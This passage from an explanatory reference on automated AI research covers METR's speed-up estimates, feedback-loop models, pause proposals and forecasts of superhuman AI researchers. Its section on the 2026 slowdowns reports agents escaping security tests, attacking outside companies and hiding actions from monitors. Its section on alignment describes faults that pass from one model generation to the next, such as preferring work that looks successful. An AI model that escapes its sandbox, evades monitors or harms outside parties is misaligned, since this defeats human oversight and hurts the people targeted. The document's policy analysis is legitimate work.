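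Anthropic's public statements have been more cautious than its internal ones. In August the company said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below 2, and that the company considered a higher figure plausible but thought the estimate more likely to be too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

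How much of the speed-up AI caused matters much more for the strength of the loop than the difference between 1.97 and 2. METR's guess of about 80% would mean that AI alone raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate. But Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for attributing the speed-up to AI. Outsiders can therefore argue about the benchmark scores, but they mostly have to trust METR's judgement about the cause.

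Time horizons are weak evidence on whether progress sped up in the past year. Anthropic gives horizons of four minutes for its best model in March 2024, an hour and a half a year later, and 12 hours a year after that. By those figures, growth slowed from a doubling about every 2.7 months in the first year to one every four months in the second. But three models are too few to establish a trend, and most of the year in which METR found faster progress came after the last of them. Mythos Preview has also reached METR's measurement ceiling of about 16 hours, so METR needs longer tasks before time horizons can show whether growth has sped up since then.

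Naam prefers data on what agents do at work to benchmarks. He thinks benchmarks mislead because a computer has to be able to score them, which favours clear-cut tasks over the messy ones that fill a researcher's day. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, published in November, he looked at the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time. Between June and October, that length grew far more slowly than either the AI 2027 scenario or an extension of METR's trend would predict. He finds the same gap in data from Google.

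Naam's data cover only four months at one company. Researchers also choose what to delegate, so if they give better agents vaguer and harder work, the success rate can stay low while the agents become much more useful. The data are still a good reason to doubt that every ECI point adds as much research as the benchmarks suggest. They don't contradict METR's main finding, because METR measured how fast Anthropic's models improve on well-specified tasks, while Naam measured how well OpenAI's models do on everyday ones.

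### How a twelvefold uplift might only double the pace

Cotra explains why a company whose researchers work 12 times as fast would improve its models at much less than 12 times the speed.

Algorithmic progress depends on compute for experiments as well as researchers' labour. In a simple model where the two matter equally, it speeds up only by the square root of the labour uplift, so a fourfold uplift makes it twice as fast. Training compute keeps growing at its old rate however quickly researchers work. If training compute and better algorithms each contributed half of the growth in capability before the uplift, doubling algorithmic progress makes capability grow 1.5 times as fast.

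| Labour uplift | Algorithmic progress | Overall pace |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 times as fast | 1.2 times as fast |
| 4 | 2 times as fast | 1.5 times as fast |
| 12 | 3.5 times as fast | 2.2 times as fast |

Even these gains fade if the uplift stays constant, because faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner. Cotra estimates that doubling the pace takes about a 4- to 9-fold uplift at first, and perhaps a 10-fold uplift to sustain after several months. She notes that this is surprisingly close to the 12-fold uplift that Anthropic's staff report. The agreement depends on giving labour and compute equal weight. If labour counted for only a third, a 12-fold uplift would make the overall pace about 1.6 times as fast.

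Higher costs can hide progress in a similar way. Economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that AI progress has accelerated but each unit of it has required more research spending than the last, according to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*. They conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

Cotra takes the doubled pace as a sign that much faster progress could follow, since better models should speed up researchers even more. That may be right, but a fairly weak feedback loop would also double the pace. The following example is this reference's own calculation, based on Cunningham and colleagues' model with returns to research set to 1.

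Without help from AI, suppose that algorithmic efficiency, training compute and outside research inputs each grow by one unit a year on a logarithmic scale. Effective compute, which combines algorithms and training compute, then grows by two units. Now add feedback at half the strength needed for self-sustaining acceleration. If algorithms grow by a units a year, then in the long run:

a = 1 + 0.5 × (a + 1)

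The solution is a = 3. Effective compute grows by four units a year, twice as fast as before, and then stays at that pace. With the calibration's 9% per point, the loop has about 56% of the strength it needs to pass the test, and the pace eventually settles at about 2.3 times the old pace. METR's result is therefore compatible with a loop that fails the test. Only a pace that kept rising without faster growth in staff or chips would show that the loop had passed.

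### Data that laboratories could publish

Cunningham and colleagues list what AI companies could publish to improve these estimates. The largest gaps are in data on how fast algorithms improve inside the companies, how the companies divide research spending between people and different uses of compute, and how much AI contributes to discoveries.

To measure algorithmic progress, outsiders need to know how much compute went into training each model since 2024. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI recently published something close to this, figures showing how the perplexity of its pre-training (how badly a model predicts text) has improved over time, and asked other companies to do the same. Perplexity could fall because of better algorithms or more chips, and publishing training compute alongside it would help to separate the two causes. Results at several model sizes would also show whether new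 algorithms work only at large scale.

Spending figures would be nearly as useful. A company could report each year what it spends on researchers, engineers, experiments and running models for its own research. Total spending alone wouldn't be enough, because the price of compute falls quickly and wages don't. A company that spends the same amount on chips two years in a row can do many more experiments in the second.

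The most important figure for the calibration is how much one more ECI point adds to research, but this is harder to measure. A laboratory could randomly assign its newest model to some teams and the previous one to others, then compare how much they get done. It could also publish how well agents perform on real problems that arise in training its models, and what share of its technical advances came from AI.

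Cunningham and colleagues suggest a much cheaper way to learn whether chips will limit the gains. A laboratory could ask its managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. Suppose doubling both would double progress. If managers thought that doubling either one alone would add about 41%, the elasticity of substitution would be about 1, and extra AI researchers could add a lot of progress even without more compute. If they thought that doubling either one alone would add nothing, the elasticity would be close to zero. Managers can be wrong, but they decide on this trade-off every year.

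Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended keeping some information private, saying that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and might give others "a roadmap" for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis. That is a strong reason to withhold research techniques, but a much weaker reason to withhold the share of a budget spent on inference, or success rates on everyday tasks, which OpenAI already publishes. If Anthropic released similar task data, and OpenAI let METR measure its unreleased models, researchers could see whether the slow progress Naam describes and the fast progress METR describes were happening in the same laboratory.

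## Whether governments and laboratories slow the process on purpose

Laboratories can also weaken the feedback themselves, for example by training new models less often or keeping a new model out of the research that produces the next one. In its June essay, Anthropic said the future depends both on whether the trend continues and on "what we choose to do if it does".

A deliberate slowdown could look like a plateau on a graph, but companies in a slowdown are able to make faster progress and choose not to. The slowdown can therefore end as soon as one company with enough chips changes its mind. The temptation to resume also grows with time. If every company stopped training for a year but the world's AI computing capacity kept growing 3.3-fold a year, the first training run afterwards could be more than three times as large as those before the pause.

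A single pause changes less than a permanent limit does. If time horizons double every four months, the best model's horizon at any date after a six-week pause would be about a fifth shorter than without the pause, but it would still double every four months. Keeping people in charge of the research permanently would require a limit that applies to each new generation of models.

### Faults that models pass on

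The main reason for slowing down concerns alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the aims its developers intended. Today's models occasionally pursue other aims. Anthropic warns that once each model builds the next, these rare faults could compound, "growing more frequent but less understood" until people lose control of the models (quoted in Goldstein, 2026, *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*).

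Models already filter training data, grade other models' answers and review code. A model that slightly prefers work that looks successful over work that is successful could pass that preference on to the model it helps build, which could pass it on in turn. Suppose a model misbehaves in one task in 10,000, and each generation misbehaves 1.5 times as often as the one before. After ten generations, the rate is about one in 170. If each generation instead removes a third of the faults it inherits, the rate after ten generations is below one in 500,000.

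In this example, the result depends on how many faults each generation removes, so spacing the generations further apart helps only if people use the time to find and fix faults. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes a similar point in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense, because studying the weak models of the time would have been like learning human psychology from bacteria. He believes today's models can teach researchers a great deal, and that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

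Anthropic also allows for the opposite, that capable and well-aligned systems will solve the problem themselves or stop. In its August experiment, agents reduced bad behaviour in small models, which gives some reason for hope, but people had chosen what to measure. Faults that nobody has thought to measure are probably the most likely to survive from one model to the next. Anthropic says that whether and how the alignment problems get solved is among the things it is least certain about.

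### What a joint pause would need

Anthropic wrote in June that slowing AI development would probably be a good thing, if anyone could do it effectively. But a laboratory that stopped alone would fall behind without making the world much safer, according to Fudan University's summary of the essay. So under Anthropic's conditions, several well-resourced laboratories at or near the frontier, in several countries, would have to agree to stop in the same circumstances, and each would need a way to check that the others had stopped.

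Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the labs' position to a problem in game theory where both sides would be better off cooperating, but each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Every AI company might prefer that they all slow down, but a company that carried on while the others stopped could take the lead.

Reliable inspections would reduce that temptation, but Anthropic argues that they are hard to arrange because training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos and use equipment with many other uses. The inspection systems for nuclear treaties also took decades to build, and Anthropic doesn't think there is that much time. It has promised to help develop the systems that a credible pause would require, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

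Inspectors could start by tracking chips, since one Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates chip manufacturing. Goldstein thinks nobody could enforce a pause without monitoring the chip supply chain. But inspectors couldn't tell from a chip count how the chips were being used. Most research compute goes to work other than final training runs, so a company could cancel its next big run, as promised, and use the chips for experiments that make the following run more efficient. Runaway improvement driven by software alone would be even harder to detect, because it needs no new chips.

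Goldstein also notes that Anthropic's discussion never mentions China. He doubts that China would join a pause, and suspects that China is interested in safeguards largely as a way to reduce the American lead.

### The slowdowns of 2026

In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a security test and attacked outside companies. Sam Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its training. By the end of the month, more than 1,100 employees of frontier companies, including Amodei, had signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". The letter asked the US government to support an international effort to deliberately slow AI development, according to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026). One OpenAI signatory, Leo Gao, compared the coming intelligence explosion to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction".

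OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. Anthropic, whose models had also breached real organisations during tests, paused some of its riskier training for several weeks that summer. In mid-August, *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) described the frontier as "sort of paused", though the companies had no formal agreement. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the slowdowns were a good first step but the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than ad hoc decisions.

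Amodei's September essay proposed three steps towards that:

1. Companies give independent evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's, so that outsiders can check their safety promises.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

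Anthropic committed to the first step. Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'* reports that Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and supported giving evaluators access.

Governments did less to slow the process. After a state visit by China's leader Xi Jinping in September, the United States announced a hotline for reporting AI incidents and a continuing dialogue between the two countries. On 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which promotes internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, and a hotline mainly helps after something has gone wrong.

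On 20 September, OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models because one of them had gained limited access to the internet. The company had teams of agents try to escape from its research systems, fixed the flaws they found and resumed training on 1 October. The pause lasted 11 days, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The public learned three weeks later that it had ended.

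In a separate review, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, found that agents could have hidden hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI says it has patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards. The reviewers had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

### A speed limit or a ceiling

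On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. No accident had prompted the delay. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller research projects continue. Dozens of engineers have moved from improving capabilities to safety and security work, and more than 100 other employees are following them.

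As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier" before using it to make future models more capable, according to Lotz's *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026). Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend.

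A 14-day wait makes little difference at present. If a new model arrives every four months, the wait adds at most about 12% to each cycle, and the previous model can keep doing research in the meantime. The delay would matter more during a runaway, because each generation would have to wait before helping to build the next. This table applies Burtsev's model with a reproduction number of 1.2, so a gain can grow by at most 20% per generation. It assumes that the work between waits takes no time.

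| Waiting period | Most generations in a year | Most a gain can grow in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 26 | 114-fold |
| 60 days | 6 | 3-fold |
| 90 days | 4 | 2.1-fold |

Anthropic's own rule would barely restrain a runaway, but the rule it wants Congress to pass might, depending on how much each generation improves. If each generation brought a threefold improvement, a 90-day wait would still allow 81-fold growth in a year. The proposed rule also exempts safety research, and better tools built around an older model might not count as a new model.

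OpenAI made a different proposal on the same day. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people, with society able to raise those limits as safety methods improve. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold, starting with their ability to monitor their models.

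Anthropic's waiting period would limit the speed of progress but not how far it goes. OpenAI's proposal would create a plateau by agreement as long as the safeguards fell short. OpenAI suggests setting the thresholds by perplexity and other tests. Perplexity would be a poor limit by itself, because reinforcement learning can make a model better at mathematics or coding without making it better at predicting ordinary text.

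### The case against slowing

Amodei himself makes part of this case in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his own father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If he is right, many people would die because of a long delay. This objection is much weaker against a six-week pause than a six-year one, and existing models could still help medical researchers during a pause.

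Competition is another reason laboratories might not slow down. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, and he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. American rivals may not stop either. Someone quoted by Scientific American said "Elon Musk would never slow down", and Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November.

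Other critics worry about who would gain power. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that Amodei spends pages on aligning AI but none on aligning the officials who could switch it off. He also thinks that rules only large companies can afford to follow would protect those companies from competition. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, has accused Anthropic of seeking such protection, and that the company denies it.

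Some people also doubt that the danger is near. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, wrote that the big companies were "all jumping on the 'recursive self-improvement' hype train". Anthropic published its June essay days after filing to sell shares to the public, and Amodei's November essay appeared 11 days after trading began. The timing is a reason to look for outside evidence, such as METR's finding of a doubled pace.

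The rough estimates of the loop's strength suggest it can't yet sustain an acceleration by itself, so a strict limit might achieve little today. But if the 22-author paper's calculation is right, a runaway would look like ordinary good progress for most of its course. Governments that waited for clear evidence might have only months left to agree on a limit, so it makes sense to prepare one before it is needed.

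Some of Amodei's opponents want him to go further. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi asks him whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country and company joined it. Such a pause would remove his objection about rivals, and his only remaining reasons to oppose it would be the lost benefits and his belief that Anthropic can build AI safely.

### How long companies can hold back

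The events of 2026 show that pauses are possible despite competition, but most of those pauses had a practical motive. A company whose agents keep escaping has to repair its systems before it can safely train more agents, and OpenAI finished its repairs in only 11 days.

Anthropic's November delay is better evidence that a company will hold back by choice, but outsiders can't check it properly. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original date, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough. The article still accepts that something was delayed, because Anthropic had told investors about a delay of "more than a month" in its October share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. Evaluators inside the companies could settle such doubts, but thezvi argues that they haven't received the full access they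 were promised.

A company that paused for longer would lose much more ground to its rivals. OpenAI says its September pause had a "real competitive cost", and it doesn't know whether its rivals follow similar standards. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling six weeks "very substantial" when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company with a three-month lead would still be ahead after one delay of that length, but a second would use up nearly all of the lead. In February, Anthropic dropped its promise never to train a model without adequate safeguards. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that stopping alone "wouldn't actually help anyone".

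Companies can't lift every limit themselves. Local opposition to data centres, for example, will last as long as residents and officials want it to. But it restricts only the supply of chips, so a company could serve fewer customers and keep its research going. It could also build in another state or country. The opposition gives safety researchers extra time only by accident, and nobody has to use that time to fix anything.

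A lasting slowdown would therefore probably need a law, or an agreement that companies can verify. Lotz reports that pressure for new restrictions is growing as the balance of power in Washington is about to shift, but so far the states have led on AI regulation. The next test comes in January. Amodei has said Anthropic will extend its delay if it isn't satisfied with its security progress. If it did so while Google kept releasing models, that would be much stronger evidence that a company can hold back for long than any of the 2026 pauses provided.

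## How forecasters and researchers weigh the outcomes

Many forecasts of automated AI research assume that nobody deliberately slows it down. The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind the AI 2027 scenario, made that assumption explicit in August 2026, and its forecasts now describe what would happen if companies went as fast as technically feasible. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) again assumed no substantial deliberate slowdown in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, which revised the group's forecasts in November after METR's report on Anthropic.

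The group forecasts three milestones. An automated coder is an AI good enough at programming that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. A superhuman AI researcher is good enough at research that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. A top-expert-dominating AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually every intellectual task.

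The table includes these forecasts, the odds Zvi Mowshowitz gave in reply in *Quickly, There's No Time*, and a pilot survey METR published in August 2025.

| Forecaster | Date | Event | Probability or date | Outcome it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's 8 experts | August 2025 | Effective compute grows three times as fast as in 2018–2023, for two years, before 2029 | 20% (median) | Human-directed acceleration or runaway |
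| METR's 10 superforecasters | August 2025 | The same | 8% (median) | The same |
| Davidson and Houlden | 2025 | After full automation, software alone brings over three years of progress in under one | About 60% | Runaway |
| OpenAI | By January 2026 | A "true automated AI researcher" | March 2028 (a target) | Full automation, at any speed |
| Toby Ord | February 2026 | "Appreciable slowing" from 2027 | No number | Plateau |
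| Clark | May 2026 | A frontier model trains its successor by itself | 30% by the end of 2027, 60% by the end of 2028 | Full automation, at any speed |
| Brendan Halstead, AI Futures Project | August 2026 | Automated coder | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 | Human-directed acceleration |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 | Runaway |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Top-expert-dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028 | Runaway |
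| Mowshowitz, *Quickly, There’s No Time* | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher in 2027 | Somewhat under 50% | Runaway |

Most of these forecasts can't be compared directly because they are about different events. One person could hold both Clark's 60% and the superforecasters' 8%, since Clark was forecasting who does the research and the superforecasters were forecasting how fast it progresses. A model could train its successor alone but take as long as people do now, and progress could triple in speed while people still chose the experiments.

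Some of the forecasts can be combined. Multiplying Clark's 60% by Davidson and Houlden's 60% gives a 36% chance that AI takes over the research by the end of 2028 and that a large acceleration follows. Nobody in the table made that forecast, and the multiplication is valid only if Clark's system could do everything AI researchers do. A model that trained one successor might still be much worse than people at other parts of the job.

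### METR's pilot survey

METR ran its survey with the Forecasting Research Institute. The eight experts had experience in AI research or in forecasting AI progress. The superforecasters had finished in the top 2% of a forecasting tournament or built a very accurate record on a public forecasting site.

The main question was about growth in effective compute, measured by how much more compute a team using older algorithms would have needed to match a newer model. If a new model uses twice the compute, and its algorithms need half as much compute for the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold. To compare models with very different abilities, forecasters had to imagine a panel of experts judging the models' relative economic value.

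METR asked whether effective compute would grow by as large a factor in any two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. This is a demanding test. If effective compute grew tenfold a year during those six years, for example, it grew a millionfold in total, and matching that in two years would require growth of a thousandfold a year.

Both groups thought that a large acceleration in physical compute was unlikely, and that post-training was the most likely part of AI development to speed up rapidly. METR then asked how their forecasts would change if AI systems reached certain milestones:

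- If AI beat people at the day-long tasks in RE-Bench, a set of AI research exercises, neither group would learn much. Many of them already expected that to happen by 2027.
- If AI did better than human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the experts' median would rise from 20% to 20.5%, and the superforecasters' from 8% to 18%.
- If a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, METR's experts would consider a threefold acceleration more likely than not. Some superforecasters would remain much more sceptical.

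METR concludes that AI success on month-long projects would resolve most of the disagreement about acceleration. This is true of the medians, where the gap between superforecasters and experts shrinks from 12 points to 2.5. The gap shrinks because the superforecasters move towards the experts, who hardly change their forecasts. Either the experts already expected AI to succeed at such projects, or they doubted that success would speed up progress much.

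The superforecasters seem to have doubted that AI would succeed at the projects. Someone who gives the acceleration an 8% chance overall, and an 18% chance if AI succeeds, can't consistently give that success more than a 44% chance. This is only a rough guide to the group's view, because the 8% and 18% are medians and may come from different people. In the closest public test so far, by Kirgis and colleagues, the graders rejected both of the agents' papers.

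The groups disagreed far more about what an acceleration would do to the world. METR asked about four extreme events, including a halving or doubling of global energy use within one year and disasters on the scale of COVID. For every event, the superforecasters' median probability was below 0.5% and the experts' was above 18%. Both groups gave higher probabilities when told to assume a threefold or tenfold acceleration, but the gap remained. The experts mostly took a threefold acceleration to mean that AI had reached general human ability. The superforecasters were split on that, and many expected physical obstacles and human intervention to limit the damage.

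The medians are sensitive to who took part, because there were only 18 participants and some of their estimates differed by several orders of magnitude. METR also says its experts don't represent AI experts in general. Only one of the eight had a doctorate in computer science.

The forecast will be settled soon, because the last two-year period that counts covers 2027 and 2028. If the pace rose steadily from twice the old rate at the start of 2027 to four times at the end of 2028, it would average three times the old rate, just enough to qualify. METR's figure of a doubled pace at Anthropic is therefore not far from the path the survey asked about, although it applies to one company and uses a different index and a later baseline.

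### Laboratory and university researchers

Field and colleagues asked researchers more about their reasoning than about their probability estimates. They invited 182 people, and 25 agreed to an interview in August or September 2025. Seven worked at frontier companies, four had left one, nine were academics, and the rest worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits.

Twenty of the 25 researchers named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself recursively. But 16 of the 25, including many who had named that risk, gave technical reasons to doubt explosive growth, most often a shortage of compute.

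Researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research through steady improvements. Academics more often expected obstacles that would require new concepts. One doctoral student doubted that current language models could produce a field-changing idea, partly because nobody can identify such an idea in advance. But one professor saw no obstacle to automating a PhD student's work, describing it as an enormous search through design choices.

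Each side has an explanation for the other's view. Laboratory researchers say they have repeatedly seen confident objections turn out to be false. Academics work in a culture that rewards criticism, and one student said that people who bring up an intelligence explosion risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Sceptics reply that AI companies answer to investors and gain from exaggerating.

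Believers also tend to leave universities for the laboratories. Confidence inside the laboratories may therefore come from who joins them as well as from what people see there. Former employees could help separate these explanations, because they have seen the inside and no longer work there. The four in this study had mixed views, but the sample is too small to settle much.

The interviewees also named things that would change their minds. One suggested a tenfold uplift for AI researchers, and Anthropic's staff now claim more than that in polls. Another mentioned a time horizon of 40 hours, and METR's latest measurement is at least 16 hours. Some of the 25 interviewees may therefore have changed their views since then.

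The sample was not random, and one author alone developed the categories for the answers, with Claude helping to sort people into them. "Twenty of 25" therefore describes the people interviewed better than it describes the field. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a November 2026 survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. That preference doesn't show how likely they think runaway improvement is, because someone who gave it only a 5% chance might still favour a slowdown if they thought 5% was far too high.

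### Why new data may not settle the dispute

Participants in the 2025 workshop described by Toner and colleagues often talked past each other because they had different ideas about how automation would proceed. The report describes four of these ideas.

In the first scenario, runaway improvement, AI handles an ever larger share of the research, and the boost to productivity grows from perhaps 20% to tenfold, then a hundredfold and a thousandfold. In the second, automation also increases, but the extra research yields too little to sustain progress, and capabilities plateau early. The third follows Amdahl's law, with people limiting the overall pace. In the fourth, the "expanding pie", each wave of automation reveals a new kind of work that only people can do, so progress may be very fast but people remain central to it. The last two are both versions of human-directed acceleration but differ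 on how fast it could go.

People who expect fast AI progress and people who expect slow progress can each explain away evidence for the other view. In 2025, frontier models had trouble using a mouse and keyboard. Someone expecting slow progress could see this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while someone expecting fast progress could blame poor software tools and predict quick improvement. When AI takes over more research tasks, those expecting fast progress see compounding gains, while those expecting slow progress see AI finishing the easy tasks and reaching the hard ones sooner.

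Toner and colleagues conclude that new data may not resolve the dispute, and that an intelligence explosion may be hard to detect or rule out in advance. This is a little too pessimistic. If a weakness comes from poor tools, it should disappear when the tools improve, so both sides could predict how long it will last. If one side had to keep extending its deadline, that would be evidence against its view.

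Several forecasters changed their forecasts by years in response to METR's November report on Anthropic, though most of them already took an intelligence explosion seriously. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that some more sceptical observers partly changed their view, while another sceptic complained that the report "is missing too much". That is a fair reason not to change one's view very much, since so much of the evidence is redacted.

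Despite their differences, the workshop's participants broadly agreed that an intelligence explosion is possible and that governments and companies should start preparing for one.

### Jack Clark's forecast

Clark based his forecast on trends across many public benchmarks, though he accepts that each has flaws. In MLE-Bench, AI systems enter 75 past machine learning competitions. The best score rose from 16.9% in October 2024 to 64.4% in February 2026. In PostTrainBench, AI agents fine-tune small language models. The best agents scored 25% to 28%, compared with 51% for models fine-tuned by professional teams. Clark finds even half the human score meaningful because the people on those teams are very talented.

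He concludes that AI can already automate much of AI engineering, and perhaps all of it. He is less sure it can automate research, because AI has shown few signs of radical creativity. When mathematicians used a Gemini model on about 700 problems posed by Paul Erdős, it produced 13 solutions, only one of which they considered interesting.

Clark gave 2027 only a 30% chance because of that doubt. If the mathematical proofs reported in November hold up, they weaken the doubt. He also thinks a fairly uncreative system could still build its successor, but more slowly. He expects someone to demonstrate this with a smaller model first, since frontier models are expensive and take many people to build.

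Clark's two probabilities imply a 43% chance that such a system arrives in 2028 if none exists by the end of 2027, since 30 of the remaining 70 percentage points fall in that year. If 2028 also ends without one, he says, the current approach to AI will have revealed a fundamental deficiency that people will have to invent a way around. His forecast is more useful than one that can always be pushed back another year, because he has said in advance what would count against it.

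### The laboratories' own expectations

Companies set targets like OpenAI's March 2028 goal of an automated researcher partly to motivate staff and attract investors. But OpenAI says it met its previous target, an automated research intern by September 2026, which is a reason to take the next one seriously. The next one is harder, because an automated researcher would have to make many of the choices that people still make for the intern.

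Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has made automated research one of the company's main priorities, according to Field and colleagues. He also put his name to the 22-author paper asking governments to prepare for an intelligence explosion. The two positions are compatible, since someone who thinks his company may succeed has good reason to warn others. In *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race*, Perrigo (2026) points out the same tension across the industry, where companies warn about self-improving AI while working to build it.

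Google's leaders have begun to use similar language. A personal blog post, *2027*, quotes the company's co-founder Sergey Brin as saying in October that Google was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill" (RSI is recursive self-improvement). Two weeks later its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that he expected this to speed up Google's work further over the next 12 months. Brin used the term loosely, to describe researchers and models building the next models together, and neither he nor Pichai forecast full automation in these remarks.

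Dario Amodei's hopes for curing diseases also imply very fast progress, but leave open whether people would be directing it.

### The AI Futures Project's changing dates

The group's timelines have shortened a lot in 2026. In April, Kokotajlo moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030, because coding agents had improved faster than they expected (Kokotajlo, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). In August, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. By November, all of the group's forecasters thought one would probably arrive in 2027, and Lifland's median for that milestone was about three years earlier than before.

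Part of the August forecast is simple arithmetic. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers twice as productive as they would be without it, a gain of 1. He assumed that this gain doubled every five months and that an automated coder would correspond to a 20-fold uplift, or a gain of 19. Going from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the automated coder in the spring of 2028.

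The forecast date depends heavily on the uplift estimate used. Anthropic's staff had estimated a fourfold uplift in the spring, and Kokotajlo used half that figure after weighing other evidence. Halving the 12-fold estimate from October in the same way gives six, which puts the automated coder in about August 2027. Using the full 12 gives February 2027, so two reasonable forecasters could differ by half a year over the same poll even if they agreed on everything else.

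The group also made forecasts from time horizons and from AI companies' revenue. All three methods gave similar dates for the automated coder, and Kokotajlo took this as a reason for more confidence. The agreement is fairly weak evidence, because the same people chose the inputs for all three. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, but admit that they may have subconsciously favored the views they already held.

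METR's report was the biggest reason for the November change. According to *Quickly, There's No Time*, Kokotajlo had thought an acceleration like the one METR found only about 4% likely. When something that unlikely seems to happen, forecasters should change their minds a lot, but also ask whether the measurement is right. Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they thought the subject was urgent. They warn that their modelling may contain errors, though they doubt any would undermine the main conclusion.

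Mowshowitz thinks the forecasters should have changed their forecasts months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing much the same acceleration. But he worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome rather than a real possibility. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if companies continued at full speed and had nothing close to a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2028.

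### How earlier forecasts have done

In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explains that the dates in the AI 2027 scenario were close to Kokotajlo's median when the group began writing. The authors also knew that each added detail made the whole story less likely to come true, so AI 2027 was never quite a prediction of the most likely future. They have since graded it several times, estimating that events were moving at roughly 65% of the scenario's speed in April 2026 and at 70% to 90% in August.

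The scenario predicted that China's best models would be six months behind, which was about right, since a later estimate put the gap at seven months. It wrongly predicted that China would merge its AI projects and make a great effort to acquire chips. Its largest error was in how prominent AI would become in public opinion, at least by the survey its authors had chosen to measure it. They also doubt that companies had reached the level of security it described.

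In November the group announced that the speed-up caused by AI was five months ahead of the scenario. In August it had been much further behind schedule than the other measures. Such a large reversal in three months probably reflects METR's new measurement more than any real change in the speed-up. If METR's estimate is too high, much of the lead will disappear.

More cautious forecasters have underestimated how much AI would speed up progress. Ryan Greenblatt argued in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) that fully automating AI research before 2028 would probably take a breakthrough large enough to break existing trends. He expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, according to Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi. METR's best estimate of the speedup at Anthropic was well above that range, and METR's team had not expected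 a substantial acceleration either.

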